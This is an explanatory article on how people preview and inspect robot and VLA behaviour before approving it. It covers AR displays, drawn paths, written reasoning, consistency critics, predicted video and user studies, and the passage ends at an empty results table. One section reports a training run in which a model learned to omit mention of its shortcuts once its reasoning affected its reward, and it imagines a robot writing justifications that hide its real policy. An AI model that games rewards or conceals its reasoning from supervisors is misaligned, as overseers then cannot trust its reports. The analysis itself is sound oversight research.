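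The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched videos of one successful and one failed attempt. One group saw nothing else, three saw a live display of the graph, the touch data or both, and the last read a text summary at the end. They rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a bottle, and then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

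| Explanation | Trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and touch | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Graph | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |

Guessing among the eight possible answers would be right 12.5% of the time. The graph led to significantly more trust and better predictions than no explanation. Touch data alone made no significant difference to either.

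For a supervisor, the predictions matter more than the trust ratings. People who had seen the graph were better at predicting the robot even after the graph was gone, so they had learned something about how the robot works. They also rated their trust about ten points higher, although all the groups were rating the same robot, with the same skill at opening bottles. The experiment didn't compare the ratings with how often the robot succeeds, so it doesn't show whether the graph made people's trust more accurate. More trust could be harmful if it makes people less willing to refuse a bad run. The experiment also doesn't show how well the graph would work as an inspection tool, because participants saw the explanations alongside videos of the robot at work and had nothing to approve.

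*Patching interpretable And-Or-Graph knowledge representation using augmented reality* (2021) uses the editing system and the trust experiments to argue for And-Or graphs. But on the most difficult bottle, whose cap the robot had to pinch at specific points, the touch network did better than the graph. A supervisor who read only the graph would have had a good overview of the steps but known little about the part of the policy that mattered most for that cap.

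### An avatar that acts out the plan

Wang, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Human-Robot Training and Cooperation with Augmented Reality*, show a way to inspect plans that combine several learned skills. The user teaches the robot kitchen tasks in AR, for instance by putting virtual milk in a virtual microwave. The robot stores each skill as an action, the conditions it requires and the changes it causes. A simplified version might look like this:

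- **Action:** heat the milk in the microwave
- **Requires:** the milk is in the microwave and the door is closed
- **Result:** the milk is hot

The robot can extend a skill to similar objects, using a list of object types the developers wrote in advance. After learning to heat milk, it may ask whether it can also heat water. A planning program then combines skills for new tasks. To make iced tea, the robot might heat water in the kettle or the microwave, add a tea bag, and cool the tea with ice cubes or in the fridge.

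Before the real robot moves, a virtual copy of it appears in the same place and carries out the plan with virtual copies of the real objects. The user can then approve or correct the plan. The virtual objects move when the virtual robot handles them (a cup moves with the hand, for example), so the user can follow the plan beyond the first grasp, which a basic overlay doesn't allow. Setup requires a fixed camera and markers on the real objects so that the camera can track them.

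This kind of preview should be good at exposing plans that make no sense. If the list of object types grouped a steel mug with ceramic ones, the robot might plan to heat it in the microwave, and the user would see the avatar do so. The preview is less suited to exposing physical problems, because the planner assumes that each skill has its stored result. It could end with a glass of iced tea even if the real kettle were unplugged. Wang and colleagues present the system as a demonstration and give no data on how well people spot bad plans with it.

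### Whether readable skills are worth their limits

Luebbers and colleagues call ARC-LfD a "safer-by-construction alternative" to end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns everything from sensor input to action, as a VLA does. They accept that ARC-LfD can represent fewer kinds of behaviour, but argue that robots generally don't need the extra expressive power.

The safety claim is partly right. Every waypoint satisfies the constraints on its keyframe, which a typical VLA can't guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the gripper at the waypoints, and only the constraints that someone has added.

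The claim that robots don't need more expressive power holds for the crate, the foam and the bowl, but not for every job. A keyframe skill doesn't adapt when the bowl moves, so a person has to move the cylinder. At two minutes per edit, this is no problem if the bowl moves once a day, but if it moves after every cup, thirty cups require an hour of editing. No fixed list of hand positions would work for folding laundry, because a crumpled shirt looks different each time. Edmonds and colleagues designed their robot's basic actions by hand, and they note that the And-Or graph can combine actions in new ways but has no built-in way to discover new ones.

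People who favour large networks can reply that a robot which adapts by itself needs far less editing. Google DeepMind's smaller VLA can now adapt to a new robot from a small set of examples, which greatly weakens the 2021 objection by Luebbers and colleagues that end-to-end systems may need a prohibitive number of demonstrations. *Constraint-Preserving Data Generation for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2025) starts from just one expert demonstration. The method splits it into skills and the free movements between them, then generates many new demonstrations with objects of other shapes in other positions. A network trained on these can handle such variations on a real robot without further training, and it keeps responding to camera images as the robot moves.

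However, the practice that helps a robot adapt to a new bowl won't teach it a new rule, such as no longer carrying water over the left half of the table. A supervisor could add this rule to a VLA's instruction, but would have to run the model to find out whether it makes any difference. With ARC-LfD, they could add a constraint and see which waypoints break it. The three existing types of constraint might not be enough for this rule, but a programmer could write a fourth.

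People can also diagnose and correct a network without being able to read it. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of a robot that crashes into a coffee table while fetching a glass mug. The user demonstrates what the robot should have done. The system then changes features of the scene, such as the mug's material, until the policy produces a movement that matches the demonstration. If the policy works with a different material, the glass was probably the cause. The user confirms whether the material should matter for the task, and the system uses this answer to correct the policy. The method needs no keyframes or graphs, but it starts from a failure, and it can only find causes among the features the system can change.

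A readable skill seems the better choice for a job that repeats the same few steps every day in a workplace that changes now and then, especially if a mistake could hurt someone. A network may be the only practical option when every object is different. A robot could also use both, with keyframes for carrying the cup across the table and a network for picking it up. The supervisor could then read and edit the route, but would have to judge the grasp by testing it.

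## Whether the preview shows what the robot will do

A headset can draw a keyframe skill from stored data, but a VLA stores no path to draw. The VLA or another program has to generate any preview, such as a line on a camera image, a paragraph of reasoning or a short video, and the arm may not do what the preview shows.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

A display has predictive faithfulness if it matches the coming motion, and causal faithfulness if it matches what produces that motion.

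Suppose a robot is about to carry a cup past a kettle, and its display shows a path curving left with the text "going left to avoid the hot kettle". The arm goes left as drawn. However, every training demonstration happened to go left, and the policy would have done the same with no kettle on the table. The displayed path was correct, but the stated reason was false. The text can also direct the motion without predicting it accurately. For example, the arm may reach for the handle because the text says "grasp the cup by the handle", and would have gone for the rim if the text had named the rim, but the fingers close a centimetre short of the handle.

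A supervisor approving a single run needs only predictive faithfulness, because whether the motion is safe doesn't depend on what caused it. Causal faithfulness matters when the supervisor draws a wider conclusion, for example that this robot avoids kettles, or edits the display and expects the robot to follow the edit.

Researchers use "faithfulness" in both a causal and a predictive sense. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use it in the causal sense. They contrast faithful reasoning with functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance whether or not it reflects how the policy chose its action. Their example is a self-driving car that gives a fallen tree as its reason for changing lanes. If the tree is the real reason, the car should drive straight on when the tree is removed from the image. Wu, Li and colleagues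 (2025), in *Do What You Say*, use the predictive sense and define a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions.

### A path the user can redraw

MolmoAct, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, draws its intended path before it moves. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space*, describe how it works. The model produces its output as tokens, the small units in which language models read and write. It starts with about 100 tokens that encode a rough depth map, which records how far each part of the scene is from the camera. Next it produces the gripper's path across the image, and finally the action. With I for the image, T for the instruction, d for the depth tokens, τ for the path and a for the action, the probability of an output is:

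p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) · p(τ | I, T, d) · p(a | I, T, d, τ)

The path has one to five points. The first is the gripper's current position, the last is its position at the end of the task, and the others are evenly spaced in time between them. Each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 255, so if the picture covers a metre of table, the smallest difference in position the path can show is about 4 millimetres. To make training examples, the researchers used another model to mark the gripper's position in every frame of recorded demonstrations, then joined the points.

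A path of five points can't show much detail. The demonstrations that Lee and colleagues recorded themselves average 112 time steps, or one point every 28 steps. The path is also two-dimensional, so a hand raised above the near edge of the table and a hand resting on the middle of it may appear at the same spot in the picture. Because the path omits the tilt of the wrist and the state of the gripper, a supervisor couldn't tell from it whether a cup will stay upright. MolmoAct also draws new paths as it works, so the path shown before the run is only a first estimate.

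The researchers checked whether the lines make sense to people. Ten participants wrote 87 instructions for 30 photographs, and people then voted on lines drawn by four models without knowing which model drew which. MolmoAct did best in the vote. This is encouraging, but a line can look right to a voter without the arm following it.

A user who dislikes the path can sketch another one. The system adds the sketch to the camera image, and the model predicts the action from the altered image and the instruction. Lee and colleagues tested this with a clean bowl and a dirty bowl. They trained the model on 100 demonstrations, each with an instruction that named one of the bowls. They then gave the ambiguous instruction "pick up the bowl", waited for the model to choose one, and tried to redirect it to the other.

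Sketching a new path scored 75%, compared with about 42% for new instructions in the participants' own words. An older VLA, π0-FAST, scored 29 points lower still when people steered it by language. The scoring presumably gave credit for partial progress, since each model had 15 trials and 75% of 15 isn't a whole number. With so few trials, the true advantage of sketching could be much smaller or larger than 33 points.

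The result means supervisors could correct a path with a finger instead of searching for the right words. It also shows that a line on the image can influence the arm. But it is weaker evidence about the lines MolmoAct draws for itself, because they affect the action by a different route. The user's sketch is part of the image the model receives, and the researchers trained the model on millions of examples with a path drawn this way. The model's own path is a string of tokens in its output. In the formula, the action depends on those tokens but also directly on the image and the instruction, so the model's own path could in principle have no effect on the action. A more direct test would replace the tokens with those of a path to the other bowl, leave the image unchanged, and see where the arm goes.

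### What MolmoAct2 kept

The successor came out in May 2026. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes five advances over the first model, none of which is a path for the user to redraw. One of the five is a variant called MolmoAct2-Think, which keeps the depth tokens but predicts new ones only for the parts of the scene that have changed since the last step.

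Fang and colleagues made the change for speed. They argue that models which generate hundreds of tokens or whole pictures before every action are too slow to control a robot in real time. They present the depth tokens as an aid to interpretation as well as performance. A depth map could expose some faults. If a glass cup is missing from it, for example, the supervisor has reason to expect a bad grasp. But the map shows the scene as the model perceives it and doesn't show where the arm will go, so it can't replace the drawn path as a preview.

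Slowness matters less for inspection than for control, because a supervisor can wait ten seconds for a drawing before a run, but a robot that waits ten seconds before each small movement is useless. A developer could therefore have the model generate a detailed path once, before the run, and skip this step during the run. But the model would then be acting without the path the supervisor had approved, so someone would have to check that it moves the same way without it.

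### Cutting the reasoning short

Other VLAs write text before they act. In a method called embodied chain-of-thought, or ECoT, the model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current step, names a movement and notes the position of objects, then outputs an action. A supervisor could find faults in this text that would not be visible in a drawn path. If the task is to pour water into the bowl and the plan includes "pour the water into the sugar jar", the model has confused the jar with the bowl. That mistake may be hard to see from a line that ends somewhere between them.

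Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, devised a test of whether such text affects the action. They stop the model after the first i parts of its reasoning and force it to choose an action immediately. They then compare this action, Aᵢ, with the action A that it chooses after reasoning in full:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two actions. Suppose the full reasoning leads to a movement of 3 centimetres forwards and 2 down, while the shortened reasoning leads to 1 forwards and 2 down. Counting only these two directions, the score is 2. A score of zero means the rest of the text made no difference to this action.

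Duan and colleagues ran the test on simulated tasks and plotted the scores over 1,000 steps. The scores were notably low when the model wrote no reasoning at all, even though one would expect the largest change in that case. The model therefore often chose nearly the same action without its reasoning. Duan and colleagues think this is probably because they started from a VLA that had learned to act without reasoning.

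In this test, a model that has always written a full page before acting may behave oddly after half a page simply because the situation is unfamiliar, which would look like dependence on the missing text. The score also doesn't show whether the robot's actions follow what the text says. To check that, a researcher could change "left bowl" to "right bowl" in the finished text and see whether the arm changes direction.

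*Fast ECoT* was mainly meant to speed up the reasoning, but its method complicates inspection. The plan changes little from one step to the next (8.4% of its content on average, across 1,110 recorded episodes), so the system reuses text from the previous step and generates the new text and the new action at the same time. In simulation, this cut the time per step from about 5 seconds to 2.2, but it also means that the current action is not based on the newest text on the display.

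An even faster version acts without waiting for the new text to finish, and takes 0.7 seconds per step. It succeeded in 77.5% of simulated trials, compared with 70.3% for the original, but its actions generally depended less on the reasoning. A higher success rate therefore doesn't mean that the text has become a better guide to what the robot is doing.

### Checking actions against the stated plan

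Wu and colleagues observe that a robot can write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. In one of their examples, the text correctly names a can of soup, but the gripper picks up the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, one of their models wrote a correct plan every time, and most failures came from the actions.

Their method, called SEAL, leaves the model as it is and filters its actions:

1. The VLA writes the next step of the plan, such as "pick up the soup".
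2. It generates ten candidate sequences of actions for that step. They differ because the model chooses its actions partly at random.
3. A simulator plays out each sequence to predict how the scene will look at the end.
4. A separate vision-language model compares the predicted final picture with the plan and gives a yes or a no.
5. The robot executes the first sequence that gets a yes.

On familiar simulated tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94–97% of trials. Its advantage over the other methods was larger, up to 15 points, on tasks that combined familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model that had practised putting A and B in a basket, and separately C, might have to put in A and C. All the methods did much worse when the background and camera position changed. SEAL still beat the next best by more than 17 points, but it succeeded only 45% of the time.

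The filter can only select from the candidates the VLA generates. If each candidate has a 60% chance of matching the plan, independently of the others, at least one of ten will almost certainly match. If each has a 5% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten will match.

SEAL makes the written plan a better forecast of what the robot will do, which a supervisor needs before the run. It also makes the plan affect the robot's actions, which it may not have done before, because a different plan would let different actions through. However, the experiments were in simulation, and SEAL predicted outcomes using copies of the same simulator, so its forecasts were far more accurate than they would be in a kitchen. On a real robot, Wu and colleagues would use a detailed digital copy of the workplace or a learned model that predicts what happens next, and either could make wrong predictions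 about the soup.

The filter also checks only the start and end of the simulated motion. If the arm carries a cup of water over an open laptop and spills nothing, the final picture looks fine. A supervisor watching the motion might object, so it would make sense to show them the simulation as well as using it in the filter.

### Rewarding consistent reasoning

A third approach changes how the model learns. Foutter and colleagues work on self-driving cars, where a VLA takes in images of the road and outputs written reasoning, then a path for the next few seconds. They first compared an existing model before and after training that rewarded accurate paths. An annotator judged both versions' reasoning in 200 driving scenes. The later version often predicted better paths even where its reasoning was no better or was worse.

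They then divided the text into a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a short decision such as "keep lane". This gives five links to check:

- The description fits the camera image.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path fits the justification.

Each link has a value R, which is 1 if the link holds and 0 if it doesn't. The overall consistency is the product R₁ · R₂ · R₃ · R₄ · R₅, so a single contradiction makes it zero.

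To apply these checks during training, Foutter and colleagues built a smaller critic model, Pinocchio, that estimates whether each link holds. They trained it on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of the examples, depending on the link. Pinocchio's accuracy on new examples was 87%, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally. They then trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States, with one reward for accurate paths and another for links that Pinocchio classified as consistent.

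Foutter and colleagues tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | Average path error (lower is better) | Path fits the justification | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.12 | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's reward raised consistency by 18 points over the reward for accurate paths alone, but made the path error about 4% larger. Another method, which rewarded agreement with an expert's reasoning, reached 57.5% consistency, so much of the improvement was possible without Pinocchio. Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels and Gemini also judged the final test, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent.

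Before the extra training, in more than half of the scenes the path did not match the written justification. A supervisor who approved those drives based on the text would often have approved something other than what the car was about to do. Even the best model had at least one faulty link in nearly four out of ten scenes.

In another test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving VLA. If each model had one attempt per scene, those rates correspond to five scenes and three scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down, and the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

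No car drove any of these paths. The tests compare predicted paths with recordings or with the model's own text, so they don't show how errors would build up on the road. Driving also differs from handling objects because a path describes most of what a car will do, while a robot arm can follow the right path and still drop a cup.

### Whether rewards make reasoning less informative

Training a model on how its reasoning looks could teach it to leave signs of problems out of the text without fixing the problems. The text would then be less useful to a supervisor.

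There is evidence for this from outside robotics. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from the company's production models, in which a language model's written reasoning affected its reward. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that it mentioned them less in the first run because its reasoning affected its reward.

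A robot could go wrong in the same way. A policy might always take the cup nearest the camera because that was usually the right one in training. If a critic rewards sensible justifications, the policy may learn to write "taking the clean cup". Whenever the nearest cup is clean, that text fits both the picture and the motion, so the critic has no basis for scoring it lower.

Foutter and colleagues can reply that their reward works differently. In Google's run, the model could apparently earn more reward by leaving out the words, whereas Pinocchio compares the text with the camera image and the path. A model that writes "slow down" while speeding up loses reward even if the sentence sounds good, and the separate reward for accurate paths discourages it from fixing the contradiction by driving badly.

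This is a good reply for predictive faithfulness, because the critic is meant to catch text that contradicts the motion. It is much less convincing for causal faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues themselves point out that a policy can write perfectly consistent text and still compute its action without using that text. A model could also learn to be vague, since "proceeding with appropriate care" is consistent with almost any path.

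As a precaution, developers can keep some tests out of training. If they never reward the model for how it behaves when someone rewrites its reasoning, that test can still show whether the text affects the model's behaviour. A supervisor has good reason to refuse a run if the text contradicts the drawn path, but only weak reason to approve it if the two agree.

Readable reasoning may also be replaced by forms that work better. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is too coarse for controlling a robot, because one sentence has to cover many successive movements and is only loosely connected to the movement needed now. Their model reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into words. On two real robots, it improved average success on parts of tasks by 40.4% and 26.3% over a strong VLA. They call this reasoning "verifiable"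 in the sense that another copy of the model can use it to predict good actions, but a supervisor can't read it.

### Predicted video as a preview

Video can show details that a sentence leaves out, such as the angle of a cup or the gap between an elbow and a lamp. Some policies already predict images of the future as part of choosing what to do. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) calls these policies world action models and describes several designs, some of which would be more useful for inspection than others.

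In one design, a video model predicts what should happen, and a second network works out the actions that would bring it about. The prediction therefore influences the actions, but it can still be a poor forecast if the second network can't achieve what the video shows. The tutorial also warns that errors in the predicted images may carry over into the actions. In another design, a single model generates the video and the actions together. Training them together can make them more consistent, but the video may not cause the actions. Other models predict the future only as a training task, or use the internal features of a video model, and may have no finished video to inspect.

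*Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) compares the futures that such models predict with what happens when the robot acts. It illustrates mismatches in which the prediction would have reassured a supervisor who previewed it. In one, the model predicted that a door was closed when it was open, and the robot took the wrong action and got stuck. In others, the model wrongly predicted that the robot would grasp an object, that the arm had a clear path, that a stamp would land inside the edge of the paper, or that a mug's handle was lined up with its hook.

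A separate video model can also preview the actions of a VLA that predicts no images itself. The video model takes the current camera image and a list of proposed actions, and generates a video of the result. The VLA then receives the last predicted image and proposes its next actions, and the two models alternate until the task is over. Unlike a basic AR overlay, this can show what happens after the first grasp, because the cup in the predicted images moves with the robot's hand.

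Errors can build up, though. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) points out that a wrong image can change both the predicted outcome and the policy's next action. If each two-second segment has a 95% chance of being right about what matters, and errors are independent, a 20-second preview has about a 60% chance of being right throughout.

The paper also argues for measuring action fidelity, or whether a change in the actions produces the corresponding change in the video. Good-looking video doesn't guarantee this. According to *ActTrail* (2026), a model may generate similar motion for two sequences of actions that would have clearly different outcomes. A supervisor could then see the gripper pick up the cup in the video even though the proposed actions would send the gripper 5 centimetres to the left. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MiraBench,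 which found that believable videos may fail to reflect changes that would make the robot fail, or be biased towards showing success.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* measures how closely generated videos follow a robot's actions by extracting the gripper's position and orientation from each video and comparing them with a replay of the same actions in a simulator. It tests many kinds of action, not just those of expert demonstrators. This matters because a model trained mostly on expert demonstrations may depict clumsy movements inaccurately. *ActTrail* tries to make videos follow actions more closely by first predicting how points in the image will move and then using these tracks to guide the video. In tests that compared two different actions from the same starting point, this made the predicted differences in the gripper's motion more accurate.

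A sensible check before relying on a video preview at work would be to see whether the video changes when the planned actions do. A technician could shift the planned grasp of a cup 5 centimetres to one side and generate a second video. If the robot still picks up the cup in the second video, the first is no evidence that the real grasp will succeed.

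## Whether people notice errors in a previewed motion

Even if a preview matches the coming motion exactly, the supervisor still has to notice what is wrong with it. Although some mistakes are obvious in a moving picture, others are not visible in it at all.

### What a moving picture can reveal

Suppose a robot is meant to carry a cup of water across a kitchen table and pour it into a bowl. If its goal is the sugar jar instead, a preview will show the cup tipping over the jar. Anyone who knows the job can see the mistake, unless the jar and the bowl are so close together that a small alignment error in the headset could explain the difference.

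The robot may also lack a constraint that nobody thought to state, such as keeping water away from the laptop. Someone watching the preview may notice this if the path crosses the laptop, but if the arm happens to pass beside it, the preview will look fine even though the constraint is missing. A preview that shows the motion as a row of ghost images of the arm also leaves out speed, so it wouldn't reveal that the arm will swing fast enough to slosh the water.

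Other mistakes concern how the skill generalises. The robot may pour accurately into a bowl in the middle of the table but miss one near the edge. A preview can show this only for the bowl positions that somebody tries.

Whether people notice an error in the robot's perception depends heavily on the display. Suppose the robot estimates the bowl's position 5 centimetres too far to the left. A simulation based on the robot's estimates puts the virtual bowl in the same wrong place, so it shows the water landing in the bowl. In AR, the supervisor sees the virtual cup pouring beside the real bowl. But a headset that draws everything 5 centimetres too far to the left produces the same picture, so the supervisor can't tell whether the robot or the headset is at fault.

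Finally, the robot may be physically unable to do what the preview shows. A preview can reveal that the elbow will hit a lamp, which depends on shapes and positions, but it is much worse at revealing that a wet cup will slip, which depends on friction and force. The software has to make some assumption about the grasp, and the simplest is that the robot's grip will hold.

A supervisor may foresee a bad grasp by seeing where the robot's fingers will close. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people worked beside a Baxter robot with or without a headset display that let them anticipate its movements. With the display, they had fewer collisions with the robot and were more likely to shift a badly placed tool or piece of wood so that the robot could grasp it.

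### Spotting collisions

The clearest evidence that a headset helps people find a fault comes from an experiment on collisions. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Everyone judged the same 14 recorded motions with each of three methods:

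- **Headset:** a row of virtual arms over the real table, shaded from light to dark to show the direction of movement.
- **Monitor:** the same row of arms with a three-dimensional scan of the table, which participants could turn with a mouse.
- **No preview:** the real arm moved, and participants pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

Half of the motions led to a collision, though participants didn't know this. The blocks partly hid one another, so it was hard to see all of them from one place, but participants could walk around the table.

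Accuracy was 15% higher with the headset than with the monitor, and each judgement took 7.4 seconds (38%) less, roughly 12 seconds instead of 19. An earlier version, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and Tellex, 2017), reports improvements of 16% in accuracy and 62% in time. Both versions report that the headset was faster, but how much faster is less certain.

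People using the monitor were not significantly more accurate than when they watched the real arm, even though they had already practised the task without a preview. This is discouraging for previews on ordinary screens, although a monitor would still let people make their judgement before anything moves. Some of the headset's advantage may come from how people saw the blocks rather than the arms. Headset users saw the real blocks, while monitor users saw a scan from one depth camera, which can't record surfaces hidden from it.

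Rosen and colleagues chose a row of arms because, in early tests, people had to watch an animation several times to inspect the whole path. For a pouring task, a supervisor might want to use the row to look for collisions and the animation to check the speed.

Accuracy alone can be misleading, because someone who answers "collision" every time will catch every collision. The researchers therefore also calculated a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

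d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of colliding motions that the person flags, and F is the share of safe motions that they flag. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who flags 90% of the collisions and 10% of the safe motions has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. Someone who flags both at the same rate has a d′ of zero. The headset did best on this measure too.

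A method with a good d′ can still be unpleasant to use at work, where most motions are safe. In the example above, if half of all motions collide, 90% of the person's alarms are correct. If only one motion in a hundred collides, about 8% are correct. A supervisor whose alarms are mostly false may start to ignore their own doubts. They may also look less carefully than a participant who has been told to look for collisions and finds one in half of the motions.

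The 14 motions came from recordings, not from a learned policy. This makes little difference to whether a person can see an arm hitting a block, but it means the experiment tested only one kind of mistake, which people can recognise without knowing the robot's task.

### Finding faults in a whole task

To judge a whole task, the supervisor has to know what the robot is supposed to do at each step. Diehl and colleagues tested with 18 people how well their AR overlay helped them find errors in behaviour a person had taught the robot. They compared AR with RViz, a standard program for displaying robot motion on a screen, using three combinations of interface and display. They concluded that AR gives more realistic feedback than traditional simulation. This is encouraging, but more realistic feedback doesn't necessarily mean that people detect a higher proportion of errors.

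Diehl later supervised a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2* (Gad, 2024), in which participants identified failures 97% of the time. In the correct version of the task, a virtual robot put a blue cube in a container and then stacked a red cube on top. The headset showed the list of planned actions, and participants could replay each one.

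The thesis tested ten cases. Three were identical successes, and the other seven contained these faults:

- The robot stacked the cubes in the wrong order.
- It put the blue cube where the red one had been.
- It let go of the blue cube too early.
- It never closed the gripper.
- It had the wrong destination for the blue cube.
- It reached for the red cube in the wrong place.
- The plan had no step for grasping the blue cube.

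The wrong stacking order was the hardest error to find because it ended with a tidy stack. According to the text, the robot was grasping the blue cube while the virtual arm picked up the red one. To find the mistake, participants had to replay the actions and compare them with the plan. This suggests that a replay button and a written plan are useful in a preview.

The 97% figure is much less informative than it looks because only four people took part. They made 28 judgements of faulty cases, so 97% means they missed about one. Even if all 28 judgements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. The thesis also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many faults people would have found on a screen or without the written plan.

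The display also gave participants a lot of help. Since a virtual gripper can't move a real cube, Gad added coloured slabs to show where each cube would end up. If the gripper failed to close, the slab at the destination stayed white, so a participant could spot this fault without watching the gripper. But if a real gripper closed on a cube and then dropped it because the surface was greasy, the slab would presumably not stay white.

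### Correcting what the robot perceives

In *Happily Error After* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023), people inspected a robot's perception before it moved. The robot had a toy hammer, screwdriver and banana in front of it, and the researchers made it overlook one of them in every trial. Participants saw a virtual table with the two detected objects, alongside a live camera view of the real table. They added the missing object, watched a virtual robot pick it up, and then sent the same movement to the real robot.

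All 56 participants did this both in virtual reality and on a screen, with one training trial and three more trials for each. In training, they took an average of 81 seconds to add the object in virtual reality and 35 seconds on the screen. Over the next three trials they became faster in virtual reality, but not significantly faster on the screen. They preferred virtual reality, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate at placing the object. The average error in training was about 5 centimetres in virtual reality and 4 on the screen. A gripper that is 4 centimetres off could easily knock over a cup. However, Wozniak and colleagues advise caution about these distances because they measured them between rough estimates of the objects' centres.

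The experiment shows that people without special training can repair this kind of error, but it gives little evidence of whether they would notice one at work. Something was missing every time, and participants were told to find and add it. A supervisor whose robot has detected everything correctly for three weeks has no such prompt to look for an error.

The participants also corrected things that weren't wrong. Many moved objects that the robot had already detected, and many tried to rotate objects whose exact rotation the robot didn't need. Wozniak and colleagues suggest that participants may have found it hard to tell what counted as an error because the virtual objects didn't look exactly like the real ones. A display may therefore have to show how much precision the task needs, for example by drawing the area within which the gripper can still pick up the cup.

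### Judging what the robot has learned

A supervisor can also try to predict, without watching a robot move, where it will succeed. Phaijit, Sammut and Johal (2023), in *User Interface Interventions for Improving Robot Learning from Demonstration*, tested this with 30 people who had no background in AI or robotics. Each person taught a virtual robot arm to sort objects into two bins by shape and colour, with nine combinations such as a white cube or a black sphere.

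The robot learned a decision tree, a series of questions about an object that ends in a choice of bin. One group saw this tree as it grew. A second group saw each object labeled "demonstrated", "partially demonstrated" or "not demonstrated". The third group saw neither. After five demonstrations and again after ten, the participants predicted whether the robot would sort each of the nine objects correctly.

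Phaijit and colleagues scored these predictions with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of objects the participant correctly expected the robot to sort, FP is the number they wrongly expected it to sort, and FN is the number they wrongly said it couldn't sort. A perfect score is 1. FP matters most for safety because it counts cases where the person approves something that will fail.

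| What participants saw | F1 of their predictions | F1 of the robot after nine demonstrations | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.77 | 0.69 | 14.3 |
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.94 | 8.7 |
| Labels | 0.94 | 0.97 | 9.0 |

Both displays did significantly better than no display on all three measures, with no significant difference between the tree and the labels. The labels may be the better choice for most people, since participants found decision trees hard to understand. Many didn't see why a tree could leave out some of an object's features until the researchers explained it.

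The prediction scores probably exaggerate how much the displays improved people's judgement. Participants with a display also had better robots, and a robot that nearly always succeeds is easier to predict. If a robot can sort all nine objects, a participant who answers "yes" every time gets a perfect score. If it can sort only seven, the same answers score 0.875. Asking everyone to judge the same robots would remove this problem.

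The displays showed what the robot knew about sorting, not how it would move.

### Previews for people teaching a robot

Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment so far, which combined AR previews with advice from a language model. In *Teaching the Teacher*, they asked 48 people to teach a robot arm to mix potting soil and to set a table. Unlike ARC-LfD, which Luebbers led earlier, their system animates the whole arm.

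Participants first divided each job into skills, such as "go to the sand bucket" and "scoop". They then moved the arm through each skill once, and the system fitted a movement primitive to the recording. They could define the end of the movement relative to an object. If a demonstration ended 5 inches above the sand bucket, the robot could repeat the movement and end 5 inches above the lime bucket. Finally, they arranged the skills in sequence to make a recipe for a task.

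The AR preview showed a skill or a whole recipe in the real workplace. Participants could pause it, change its speed and walk around it. They could also watch up to four virtual robots at once, each applying the same skill to a different object. This let them check whether the skill generalised, because a scooping motion that suits the sand bucket may look wrong over the lime.

The language model, GPT-4o, gave advice on the list of skills. When one participant listed only "scoop material" and "pour material", the model recommended separating the movement to the bucket from the scooping so that the robot could reuse each part. It also commented on the demonstrations, using pictures from the start and end of each one and a plot of the arm's path. These comments were not associated with better robot performance, and the model sometimes misidentified objects.

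Moorman and colleagues divided the participants equally among four conditions: AR, the language model, both, or neither. Everyone could also replay skills on the real robot. After up to 40 minutes of teaching per job, the researchers ran the recipes on the real arm and counted the share of steps it completed. The tasks included two that participants knew about while teaching, two new ones, and the two known tasks with the objects in new places. The average scores were:

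| Help available | All tasks | Known tasks | New tasks | Known tasks, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
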